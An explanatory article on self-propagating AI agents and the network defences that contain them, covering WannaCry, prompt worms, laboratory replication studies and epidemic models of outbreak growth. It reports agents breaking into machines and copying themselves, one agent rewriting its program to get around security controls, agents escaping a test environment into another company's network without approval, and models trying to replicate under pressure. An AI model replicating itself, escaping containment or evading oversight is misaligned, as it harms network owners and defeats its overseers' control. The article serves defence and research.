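# Containing self-propagating AI agents through automated network defence and penetration testing

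## What is a self-propagating AI agent, and how does it differ from an ordinary worm?

A self-propagating AI agent is a program that breaks into other computers and starts working copies of itself on them, using a language model to make its decisions. A language model is software that can write prose, computer code and commands after training on a very large body of text. An agent is a program that lets such a model act by running the commands the model writes and feeding the results back to it. News reports often call the self-propagating kind an "AI worm", after the computer worm, a much older kind of program that also copies itself from machine to machine. A team led from the University of Toronto built an AI worm in 2026 inside a sealed test network. The defences for containing such an agent are mostly those already used against human intruders and ordinary worms, and more and more of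 them run automatically. Some probe a network for weak points before an attacker does, and others watch the network and cut off machines that behave oddly.

### WannaCry, a worm with fixed code

On Friday 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry began locking computers and demanding money to unlock them. It affected more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, on the attack's effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The worm locked devices at 34 of those trusts and at 595 general practices.

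WannaCry relied on a flaw in Windows file sharing. A flaw that an attacker can use is called a *vulnerability*, and the code that takes advantage of it is called an *exploit*. WannaCry carried its exploit with it. Once on a host (any single machine on a network), it looked for others with the same flaw, ran the exploit against them and installed itself, without anyone having to open an attachment. Moving from one compromised host to others on the same network is called *lateral movement*. WannaCry did this automatically, which is why organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst hit.

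Human intruders often steal *credentials*, the passwords and keys that prove a user's identity, and log in as staff. They then try to raise their *privilege*, the amount of control a machine allows an account, from ordinary user to administrator. WannaCry could skip these steps because its exploit gave it direct control of the machine. It also made no further use of the machines it locked. A *botnet*, by contrast, is a large group of hijacked devices that a criminal keeps and uses together. Mirai and Kimwolf are two well-known examples.

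Microsoft had issued a *patch*, a software fix, in March 2017. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to apply it. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had Windows machines that lacked the patch or were too old to receive one.

A kill switch, more than the patch, stopped WannaCry on the day of the attack. The worm tried to contact a particular web domain, and after a researcher activated the switch behind it that Friday evening, new infections no longer locked their hosts. (Scientific American's *WannaCry Report Shows NHS Chiefs Knew of Security Danger* names him as Marcus Hutchins.) The switch did not repair the machines, however. Between 15 May and mid-September the health service identified another 92 organisations whose machines were contacting the domain, and some of those may well have been new infections. The patch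 gave each computer that had it lasting protection, because it left WannaCry no way in and the worm could not devise a new one.

The National Audit Office found that properly managing internet-facing *firewalls*, filters that let through only the traffic their owner permits, would have protected organisations whether or not they had patched. About 5% of the health service's equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing patches, and trusts could have protected those machines by isolating them from the rest of the network.

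### What a language model adds

The author of a fixed-code worm chooses its methods before release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the Toronto agent, calls this "encoded logic" and contrasts it with the agent's "generated logic". The agent examines a host, guesses what is wrong with it, writes an attack to suit the guess, and reads the result. After enough failures, it tries another guess. The same program can therefore attack a server through a known software flaw and a small household device through a factory-set password. It can also read a newly published security advisory and act on it, even if the flaw became known after the model's training ended.

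Some ordinary worms carry several exploits, and existing attack tools can try a great many against a target in sequence. Guan and colleagues argue that such programs differ from an agent because they follow checks and steps that somebody wrote beforehand, and do not reconsider an ambiguous result or combine clues from different machines. This distinction seems right, and it matters most for weaknesses that are not faults in any one product, such as the same password on two servers or a folder that anyone can write to. These weaknesses look different on every network, and no software company can issue a patch for them.

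This is why fixing one flaw is no longer enough to stop the agent, a conclusion that The Hacker News, a trade publication, also draws from the Toronto work. But every fix still removes a path, and a host with no path left is as safe from the agent as a patched computer was from WannaCry. The Toronto team planted at least one weakness on every host in its network, so its trials show what an agent can do where a path exists, but not how often one exists on a well-kept network.

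The Toronto agent's flexibility also makes it slower than a fixed-code worm such as WannaCry, and it needs far more computing power. A fixed-code worm replays its exploit as fast as the network allows, whereas the agent needed hundreds of queries to its model for each target.

### Worms made of prompts

The term "AI worm" also covers something different, the *prompt worm*. A prompt is the text a language model receives as input, and a prompt worm is text that gets AI applications to pass on copies of it.

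The best-known example is Morris II, which its makers tested on email assistants. These assistants store incoming mail and search it for useful passages when drafting replies. If a stored message contains instructions that the model follows, the model may repeat them in its reply, along with private details from other messages. The recipient's assistant then stores that reply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the tests, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, roughly one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The tests took place in a controlled setting, and the paper adds that nobody had observed such a worm on public email systems.

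ClawWorm, which The Hacker News dates to March 2026, went further. It appears to be the same work as *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The worm targeted OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run continuously on their own machines, with more than 40,000 active installations. A single message could lead one assistant to write the worm's instructions into its own configuration file, so that they survived a restart, and then pass them to other assistants in shared chat channels. Across 2,250 trials on an isolated network, the attack succeeded 63% of the time and spread up to five hops. Models tend to paraphrase, and the worm's text often degraded as it passed between assistants.

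Prompt worms are harder to distinguish from self-propagating agents when they target OpenClaw, because an OpenClaw assistant can run commands on its host and a hijacked one will run the worm's. The two still differ in which machines they can infect. ClawWorm spreads only among machines whose owners have already installed a suitable assistant, and it uses that assistant's model. A self-propagating agent brings its own attack method to machines that may have no AI on them, and must find a model to run. They therefore need different defences. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's own sandbox, a setting that isolates the assistant from the rest of the machine, blocked the attack completely, though none of the public configurations they surveyed had switched on the controls that would break the cycle of infection. No setting in an AI application will protect a file server from an agent that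 attacks the server directly. The discussion below covers self-propagating agents, and prompt worms only where the two overlap.

### Four things the agent needs at every step

To spread to another host, the agent must be able to reach it, gain access, get enough computing power to run or query its model, and launch the copy. A defender can act on each of these requirements.

An agent can attack only the hosts it can send traffic to, so limiting its reach comes first. Firewalls do this at the edge of a network. *Segmentation* does it inside, by dividing the network so that each host can reach only the few others it needs. *Zero trust* is stricter and requires identity and permission to be checked afresh for every access request, even one from a machine on the same network. The Toronto network had none of these controls. Every host could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues describe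 as a worst case.

A self-propagating AI agent may get in through a software flaw, a careless setting or a stolen password. Patches fix the flaws, but to deal with the rest an organisation has to know its own weaknesses. It usually finds them through *penetration testing*, an authorised attack on a system that shows its owners what to fix. A language model that is good at breaking into systems is also good at penetration testing, so defenders can use it too.

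Unlike WannaCry, the Toronto agent needs a lot of computing power. Its model fits on a single graphics processor, a chip that runs AI models quickly, but it needs a large one with 80 gigabytes of memory. Most office computers don't have one, and neither do television boxes, so a copy of the agent on a weak host sends its queries to a copy on a more powerful host. The Hacker News advises defenders to isolate their graphics processors with particular care. This helps, but the powerful host can be on another network. In the Toronto trials, the first queries went to machines outside the target network that stood in for earlier victims, and only a limit on outgoing traffic would have blocked them.

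How easily an agent can be stopped also depends on who runs its model. If the agent queries a commercial model through a stolen account, the company providing the model can close the account. The Toronto team used an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it. No company can remotely switch off a downloaded copy.

After taking control of a host, the agent still has to copy its files across, install the other software it needs and start the copy running, all on an unfamiliar machine. These steps leave traces. *Intrusion detection* monitors network traffic or system records for signs of an attack. *Endpoint detection and response* is software on each host that monitors for suspicious behaviour and can isolate the host when it finds some. Both can also catch the earlier stages. The Toronto agent produced many signs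 that they could have detected, including regular connections through unusual channels and the same credentials used on many hosts. But its makers deliberately made no attempt to conceal its activity, and they warn that a criminal's version might be much harder to detect.

Since the agent needs all four things at once, a defender who reliably denies it any one of them stops it at that host. The denial must be reliable because the agent can keep trying. In the Toronto trials, when one copy gave up on a difficult host, other copies came back to it later. Suppose that a defence lets only one attempt in four succeed, and that attempts are independent. After ten attempts, the probability that the agent has got in is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. A missing network route, by contrast, blocks every attempt to use it, however many copies try. So measures that remove a possibility altogether are more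 useful against a persistent agent than measures that only make each attempt more likely to fail, unless the failed attempts also raise an alarm that a person or program acts on.

### Released by a person, or spreading on its own initiative

Such an agent might get loose in two ways. In the first, a person releases it for money, espionage or sabotage. Guan and colleagues studied this case, in which someone starts the first copy and no human gives any orders after that.

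In the other case, nobody orders the break-in. An AI company or one of its customers gives an agent a task, and the agent breaks into other machines as a means of completing it. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) compares this to the genie of folklore, who grants a wish as it was worded rather than as it was meant. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were taking a test got out of their testing environment and entered the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face. No human knew of the intrusion or had approved it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). The agents had found reachable targets and ways in, but the incident stopped short of self-propagation because they did not copy their own parameters out or launch themselves anywhere else, and their models went on running on OpenAI's computers.

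Prevention differs greatly depending on whether a person releases the agent or the agent acts on its own initiative. Police can pursue a person who releases an agent, but training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against that person, who can run an open-weight model on a private machine and work around the refusals. When an agent acts on its own initiative, the developer's training and supervision matter much more, and the developer can turn the agent off as long as it runs only on the developer's computers.

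Once an agent is attacking somebody else's network, it matters much less whether a criminal launched it or nobody did. Patches, firewalls, segmentation, zero trust and the monitoring of hosts and traffic work the same way in both cases, because they act on what the agent does. Removing it from an infected host is also the same. The defender may face a different kind of model, though. A criminal's agent would probably rely on a small open-weight model, as the Toronto one did. An agent that escaped from a leading AI company might be far better at finding ways in, but Guan and colleagues note that the largest models need too much computing power to travel inside a stand-alone worm. Such an agent would have to take over much more hardware before a copy could run.

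## What have self-propagating agents been shown to do?

Almost all the evidence about self-propagating agents comes from laboratories. The earliest experiments tested only whether a model could copy itself, not whether it could break into another computer.

### Copying without a break-in

In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China told two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to set up running copies of themselves. Over ten trials one model succeeded half the time and the other 90% of the time, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*. The models made a plan and dealt with obstacles, for instance by shutting down conflicting programs or restarting the machine. But they already had all the access they needed. Copying software onto a machine you control is ordinary system administration, so the result is weak evidence that the models could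 spread across other people's machines.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divided the problem into 86 tasks in 20 families. These make up RepliBench, a test suite that Black, Stickland and colleagues published in 2025. The tasks cover obtaining resources such as computing power, taking a copy of a model's *weights* (its parameters), starting the model on other computers, and keeping it running there. Five leading models of the time completed many of these tasks, but Black and colleagues judged that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

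Models' success rate on the institute's replication tests then rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to a review that the institute published in December 2025 and that Transformer covered in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The tests cover separate tasks, and the institute does not claim that a model able to pass them all could replicate itself from start to finish. If replication took five steps in a row and a model had a 60% chance of success at each, with one attempt per step, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time (0.6^5). The models handled the websites of computing providers well, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and to hold on to those machines. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

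### Palisade's experiment: a break-in, then a copy

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested break-ins and copying together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs in which an agent had to break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer a request.

The agent ran on one of two machines on an isolated network, and the other ran a web application with a single, simple flaw. The application held login details for the server it ran on, which real web applications rarely do, and that server had graphics processors powerful enough to run the model. The prompt named the target, but the agent had to find the flaw and decide how to use it.

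The team tested four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and six commercial models. The Qwen models copied themselves, but the commercial models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. The commercial models' scores therefore measure skill at the task rather than self-replication in the strict sense.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
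|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Excluding refusals is reasonable when estimating what a determined person could do, since such a person can work around them. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 7% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 15%. The samples are also small. Twelve successes in 36 runs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 50%, so the tie between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable.

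Most of the Claude failures came after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. The improvement came from moving and starting the model. The targets were too easy to show whether the models had also become better at breaking in. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* identified this rate of improvement as what was new about the work.

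A worm's copies must also be able to spread. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked further targets, the success rate fell from 19% at the first hop to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Palisade's test software started most of these later attacks from saved images of the infected machine. In a separate demonstration, the copies spread without this help. Qwen3.6-27B received one prompt on a rented machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time. Each machine already held the address of the next. This was a single completed chain, so it does not establish a success rate. If each hop succeeded at the 33% rate that the model achieved in the basic test, three in a row would happen about one time in 27.

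### Would anyone notice the traffic?

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, likened Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" in comments reported in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expected the results to look much less frightening in a company with even medium monitoring, and pointed to the noise an attacker would make by sending 100 gigabytes through the company's network for every new host. The largest Qwen model in the tests is about 119 gigabytes, and copying it would fill a one-gigabit-per-second office connection for about 16 minutes.

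Air and colleagues agree that their targets lacked the defences of a real deployment and that defenders can look for large transfers. They reply that such transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that their agents moved the files by different methods in different runs. They also stress that a new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder, a figure they cite from the security company Mandiant.

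This reply is strongest for AI companies and research clusters, which are also the most likely to have suitable graphics processors. O'Reilly's objection seems right for an ordinary office network. The ten-day figure covers intrusions of every kind, few of which begin by sending 119 gigabytes to a machine that has never received a transfer that large. A simple automatic limit on outgoing traffic could trigger within minutes.

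### The Toronto trials

An agent can avoid most of this traffic by leaving the model where it is. The Toronto agent, which Guan and colleagues described in June 2026, does this on every host without a suitable graphics processor. The test network had 33 virtual machines set up as Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices, and 5 of them represented machines with such a processor.

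The team ran 15 seven-day trials, each starting from a single copy of the agent. On average, the agent correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 hosts, gained administrator control of 23.1 (70% of the network) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper gives 73.8% for hosts under administrator control, apparently as a share of the 31.3 whose weakness the agent had identified. The longest line of descent ran to seven generations. The agent took about five days to reach half the network.

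Individual attempts failed more often than these totals suggest. The agent identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but gained administrator control in only 44%. The 44% figure is low partly because copies of the agent repeatedly attacked hosts that were hard to compromise. When every host is given equal weight, the rate is a little over half. In two-thirds of the failed exploitation attempts, the agent chose a suitable approach but wrote faulty code. It did worst against web applications, Windows and hosts that required a stolen password. Once it controlled a host, it started a working copy there 88% of the time.

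That 88% depended a good deal on the researchers' help. Without it, the model kept making errors when it installed software on unfamiliar machines, so the team wrote tools that did most of the installation and left the model to handle the exceptions. They also built a framework that recorded what had already failed, supplied information about known flaws, and forced the model to drop approaches that weren't working. Guan and colleagues conclude that earlier tests had underrated small models by giving them too little support. If so, a model that is harmless on release can become dangerous later, when somebody writes better software around it. But writing that software takes skill, and the team withheld the details of its own from the public paper.

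The main trials also simplified how the agent obtained computing power. The team had only 30 graphics processors for all its parallel networks, so every copy sent its queries to a shared pool instead of installing its own model. In a separate test, the agent installed a model in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the speeds in the main trials may be optimistic, since an agent that began with a single processor might have to wait to use it.

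The agent also rewrote its own program several times, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine it occupied. The team had expected that an agent in control of a virtual machine could defeat any safeguard inside it, so they had put their containment in the software layer underneath. They also confirmed each infection from outside the virtual machine, because they could not trust logs the agent could change. Endpoint detection software has the same weakness on a real host, which is one reason to have it report to a separate system.

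Guan and colleagues planted a weakness on every host, left the network undivided, and ran no endpoint detection, antivirus or active firewall. They reply that these limits apply to their prototype and not to the kind of threat it represents. That is a fair defence of their main claim that a small model can find its own way into varied machines and launch copies there. It doesn't help much in predicting how far such an agent would get in a real company. David Lie, a Toronto professor who gave the team feedback on its manuscript but was not directly involved, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures soon.

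### Anthropic's television boxes

The Palisade and Toronto experiments relied on processors made for data centres. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published experiments on whether an agent could do without them.

The team bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The Toronto agent made hundreds of queries per target. On the television boxes, 300 replies of 500 tokens each would take about four and a half days.

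Even a large number of boxes would provide limited computing power. Anthropic based its estimate on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, mostly boxes of this type. A fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the model, according to Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report on the research. But its combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors, which would fit in five ordinary AI servers. Anthropic's researchers called their estimate of speed and reach rough because it drew on one kind of gadget and one past botnet, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026).

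Another experiment tested whether a small model could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. A Qwen model with nine billion parameters did so on eight of nine types of machine, from small developer boards to Mac computers. Agents could also leave notes for their successors, and only these notes changed between generations, not the model. Kumari reports in *TVs, appliances could become launchpads for AI-driven attacks* that the success rate for getting the model running was 45% in the first generation and at least 61% in later ones. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* gives a figure of 84% for the best later generation.

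The researchers tested the full cycle on eight emulated Android devices (software imitations of real ones) in Google's cloud. An agent driven by GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, started on one device and had to find the next, transfer files, set up a model there and repeat the process. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The devices had a maintenance connection open with no password, so the agent did not have to break in.

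GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for a television box. It ran on a separate server throughout the test and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. None of the other open-weight models Anthropic tested could finish the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. As Tom's Hardware points out, the experiments did not show a small model replicating itself across consumer hardware, which is the danger Anthropic was warning about.

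### Was it a worm?

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, objected in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the "exploit" in the emulated network was trivial. He also said that an agent might save criminals the work of adapting malware to each new kind of device, but that Anthropic had not demonstrated this "in a compelling way".

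Bailey also objected to the word "self-replicating", because Anthropic's agents, unlike an ordinary worm, did not make full copies of themselves. In one experiment the researchers split one model across many machines, and in another they had a large model set up small ones. Bailey expects a real AI botnet to work more like a *dropper*, a small program that gets onto a device and then installs other code. Each device would hold a lightweight coordination tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

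Anthropic had largely conceded the first objection. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026), its researchers acknowledged that they had made the hacking step easy, and the company wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The company argued that agents are getting better at each separate step.

The second objection matters in practice to defenders. In the emulated network, GLM-5.2 ran on one server, and shutting it down would have left eight devices with small models that could not continue on their own. The Toronto design is closer to a true worm because each host gets the whole agent program, and capable hosts are meant to get the model too. Even there, copies on weak hosts depend on stronger ones. When an agent depends on a model on another machine, a defender can try to find and cut the connection, although an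 agent with access to several such models could switch to another.

Anthropic forecast that small models would be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. It expected small agents that carry their own weights to follow soon after, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The forecast is about small models matching GLM-5.2, which succeeded in a test with no real break-in, so matching it would not show that they could get into well-protected devices. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, told Engadget that he would have said the time to worry seriously was around the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic may know things about current research that he does not. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the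 University of Illinois, found the results unsurprising and in line with other recent work, but cautioned in the ETV Bharat report that nobody had independently verified them.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Jaydeep Singh, who manages the security company Kaspersky's business in India, told Kumari in October 2026 that "we have not yet seen a fully autonomous AI worm spreading across real networks". Even the July intrusion into Hugging Face involved no self-propagation. An agent that spread slowly and quietly among neglected devices might go unnoticed for some time, so the lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for a worm as conspicuous as WannaCry.

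It is also unclear how often an agent would try to spread without being told to. In the Fudan, Palisade and Toronto experiments, the researchers told or designed the agent to replicate. AISI's 2025 review reported no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously, according to Transformer. However, Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by B. Zhang, Yu and others in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of computers and were under operational pressure.

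SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on one shared program with competing objectives and ended up using self-replicating malware against each other. The agents spread malware rather than copies of themselves, but the experiment shows that a model may turn to self-copying code to pursue another goal.

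### Spread against an active defender

None of the experiments on spreading included a defender who responded to the attack. The Toronto hosts could record events, but nobody acted on the records. Palisade's targets had no defensive layers, and Anthropic's emulated devices were open to anyone who could reach them. No experiment has therefore measured how soon monitoring would catch a self-propagating agent, how many copies it would have launched by then, or whether isolating the infected hosts would stop the spread. Guan and colleagues say that surviving copies can retake hosts that a defender has cleaned. The agent's design makes this plausible, but their trials did not test it because they had no defender.

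The closest evidence is a July 2025 risk assessment by Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues, which the Toronto paper discusses. None of the 17 models they evaluated completed a full attack against state-of-the-art defences. Those models are now more than a year old, and Guan and colleagues argue that such evaluations understate what a model can do inside a better framework. The finding suggests that good defences would have made a difference in Toronto, but it doesn't measure how much.

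The search for targets is also largely untested. Palisade gave its agent the name of the server to attack, and the Toronto agent searched a small network in which every host was vulnerable. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would probably be finding servers with enough graphics processing power that an agent can reach and break into. An agent that had to scan thousands of protected machines to find one such server would give a defender many more chances to notice it.

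No one has tested an agent that tries to hide while it spreads, as a criminal's agent probably would. An agent that scans slowly and splits its file transfers over several nights sets off fewer alarms, but it takes longer to reach each new host.

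## What decides whether an outbreak grows or dies out?

An outbreak of a self-propagating agent grows if each copy launches more than one further copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. If the average is below one, the outbreak shrinks and ends. An agent that hides can still spread faster than defenders remove it, provided that hiding delays the defenders by more than it delays the agent.

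### Infection, removal and the threshold

The mathematics that epidemiologists developed for diseases applies to computers with little change. Let N be the number of hosts the agent can infect, and I the number infected at a given moment. Suppose each infected host infects b others a day at the start, when almost every host is clean. The outbreak then gains bI hosts a day. Later, some of the hosts that the copies attack are already infected. Only attacks on the clean share, 1 − I/N, can add new infections, so the gain falls to bI(1 − I/N). Without a defender, the number of infected hosts follows a *logistic curve*, which climbs almost exponentially at first, is steepest when half the hosts are infected, and levels off as clean hosts run out.

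Now add a defender who isolates or cleans infected hosts at a rate g. The average removal time is 1/g, so a g of 0.5 a day means that a host stays infected for two days on average. The number of infected hosts changes at the rate

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI

At the start, I/N is close to zero, so the right-hand side is roughly (b − g)I. The outbreak grows if b is larger than g and dies out if b is smaller. The ratio b/g is the *reproduction number*, the average number of further hosts that one infected host infects before it is removed. Fast detection raises g, while segmentation and patching lower b. Since only the ratio matters, halving b has the same effect as halving the removal time.

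This equation assumes that the agent can reinfect a cleaned host, which is realistic if the defender wipes the machine without fixing its weakness. If the reproduction number R is above 1, the outbreak then settles where new infections balance removals, with a share 1 − 1/R of the hosts infected. At R = 2, half the hosts are infected at any time, even though the defender keeps cleaning machines. If the defender also fixes the weakness, every removal shrinks N and the agent eventually runs out of targets. In both cases, the outbreak grows at the start only if R is above 1.

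Keeping R just below 1 is a poor goal because an outbreak can still infect many hosts before it dies out. Each initially infected host leads to an average of R more infections, then R² more, and so on, for an expected total of 1/(1 − R), including the first host. That total is two hosts when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9, and ten infections is a serious outbreak on a small network.

### A worked example from Toronto

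The Toronto agent took about five days to reach half of a 33-host network that had no defender. Under logistic growth, the ratio of infected to clean hosts multiplies by the same factor every day. It starts at 1 to 32 and reaches 1 to 1 at the halfway point, so it grows 32-fold in five days. That gives a growth rate of b = ln(32)/5, or about 0.69 a day, so the number of infected hosts roughly doubles each day at first. To keep the reproduction number below 1, a defender would have to remove infected hosts within an average of 1/b, or about 1.4 days.

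Many organisations are much slower than that. Mandiant's median time for detection alone is ten days. If removal took that long, the reproduction number would be about 7, and about 86% of the hosts would be infected at any given time.

If segmentation lets each host reach only a quarter of the others and b falls in proportion, to 0.17 a day, the defender's time limit is 5.8 days. If the agent instead works ten times faster on the unsegmented network, b rises to 6.9 a day and the limit drops to about 3.5 hours. With both changes, the limit is about 14 hours.

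Whether b falls in proportion depends on how the agent finds its targets. It does for a worm that attacks random addresses, because blocked routes waste three-quarters of its attacks. But an agent that lists its reachable targets and works through them may lose no time. At 0.69 infections a day, one copy would need more than 11 days to get through eight hosts, so blocking its access to the other 24 would not slow it at first. Segmentation can still contain such an agent if it divides the network into four closed groups of about eight hosts, because an outbreak that starts in one group cannot leave it, however slow the defender is.

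The Toronto figures illustrate the method but are not predictions, because Guan and colleagues report that growth was linear at first, not exponential. Linear growth from one host to half the network in five days adds about three hosts a day, which gives about four infected hosts after one day, compared with two on the logistic curve. Each early copy would therefore have been spreading faster than 0.69 a day, and on these assumptions a defender present on the first day would have needed a removal time of about 16 hours. Later, the logistic curve overestimates the spread, giving 26 infected hosts after seven days, whereas the trials averaged 20.4.

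The trials' shared pool of graphics processors may have kept growth linear. According to Guan and colleagues, each trial could run only about ten queries at once, and this limit did not rise as the agent spread. New copies would then have to wait for the model instead of speeding up growth. If so, an agent that installed its own model on captured processors could spread at an accelerating rate, which the main trials did not show, and a defender who disconnected those processors would slow every copy at once.

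### Code Red and Slammer

The model has worked much better for fixed-code worms. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted a logistic curve to the attack traffic that one organisation received from Code Red. The worm spread in July 2001 through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software and chose its targets at random from all internet addresses. The curve fitted well and implied that each infected server infected about 1.8 others an hour in the early stages. At that rate, the outbreak would have died out only if infected servers had been removed in under 33 minutes on average.

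Code Red went dormant and then revived on 1 August with the same program, but this time the fitted rate was about 0.7 an hour. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had fixed slightly more than half the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between. For a worm that scans at random, fewer vulnerable hosts means proportionally fewer hits, so patching some machines slows the spread to unpatched machines too.

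An earlier version of Code Red spread linearly and never infected many machines. Its random number generator always started from the same value, so every copy worked through the same addresses. More copies produce faster growth only if they do different work. The Toronto agent's copies reserved targets to avoid this duplication.

Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, spread far faster. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. They reported at least 75,000 victims and attributed the speed to the worm's scanning method, which did not wait for replies. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, the same team wrote that human response was ineffective.

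| Outbreak | Infections per infected host at the start | Removal time needed to contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto agent, undivided network | 0.69 a day | under 1.4 days |
| Toronto agent, each host reaching a quarter of the others | 0.17 a day | under 5.8 days |
| Toronto agent, ten times faster | 6.9 a day | under 3.5 hours |
| Code Red, July 2001 | 1.8 an hour | under 33 minutes |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 4.9 a minute | under 12 seconds |

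A person could do the work in the first two rows, at least on weekdays, but the bottom two allow only automatic responses. Guan and colleagues expect defenders to have less time to respond to an agent as processors and models become more efficient.

### How many networks have to take part

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) tested two automatic defences against a simulated worm like Code Red. *Blacklisting* drops all traffic from the address of any host identified as infected. *Content filtering* drops any traffic that contains a signature, which is a pattern in the worm's code. The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable hosts among the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses, and each infected host sent ten probes a second.

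Blacklisting contained the worm if it acted within 20 minutes of each infection. The simple model gives the same limit, since a host sending ten random probes a second takes 20 minutes on average to hit a vulnerable one. At about six probes a second, Code Red's average was 33 minutes. Content filtering worked with a delay of up to two hours, because a single signature, once deployed everywhere, stopped every copy at once. The researchers counted a worm as contained if it reached no more than 1% of vulnerable hosts within 24 hours in 95% of simulations, a strict standard chosen because luck matters early in an outbreak. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable hosts on average, but about 80% in the unluckier runs.

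An adaptive agent probably leaves the defender with the shorter limit, the one for blacklisting. Moore and colleagues note that content filtering loses its advantage against a worm whose code changes from copy to copy, and would do no better than blacklisting if every copy needed its own signature. An agent that writes a new attack for each host comes close to that case. The rest of its program and its model file may stay the same, though, which would give a filter something to match.

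These results assume that every network on the internet takes part and learns of each infection immediately. With a more realistic map of the internet and content filtering that reacted in two hours, the outcome depended heavily on which networks took part. The worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable hosts in a day when 75% of customer networks filtered traffic at their borders, but less than 5% when only the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered it. Traffic between other networks passes through these providers, so a few of them can block more routes than thousands of their customers can.

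In simulations, a worm sending 100 probes a second infected at least 18% of vulnerable hosts even when the top 100 providers blocked it, however quickly they reacted. These providers covered about 99% of the routes, but each infected host could still infect about 0.3 others an hour through the remaining 1%, enough to multiply an outbreak more than a thousandfold in a day. The simulated defenders never cleaned infected hosts. The simple model suggests that the outbreak would not have sustained itself if they had also removed each infected machine within about three hours. Combining incomplete blocking with moderately fast removal can therefore stop an outbreak that neither would stop alone.

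### Limiting how many addresses a host may contact

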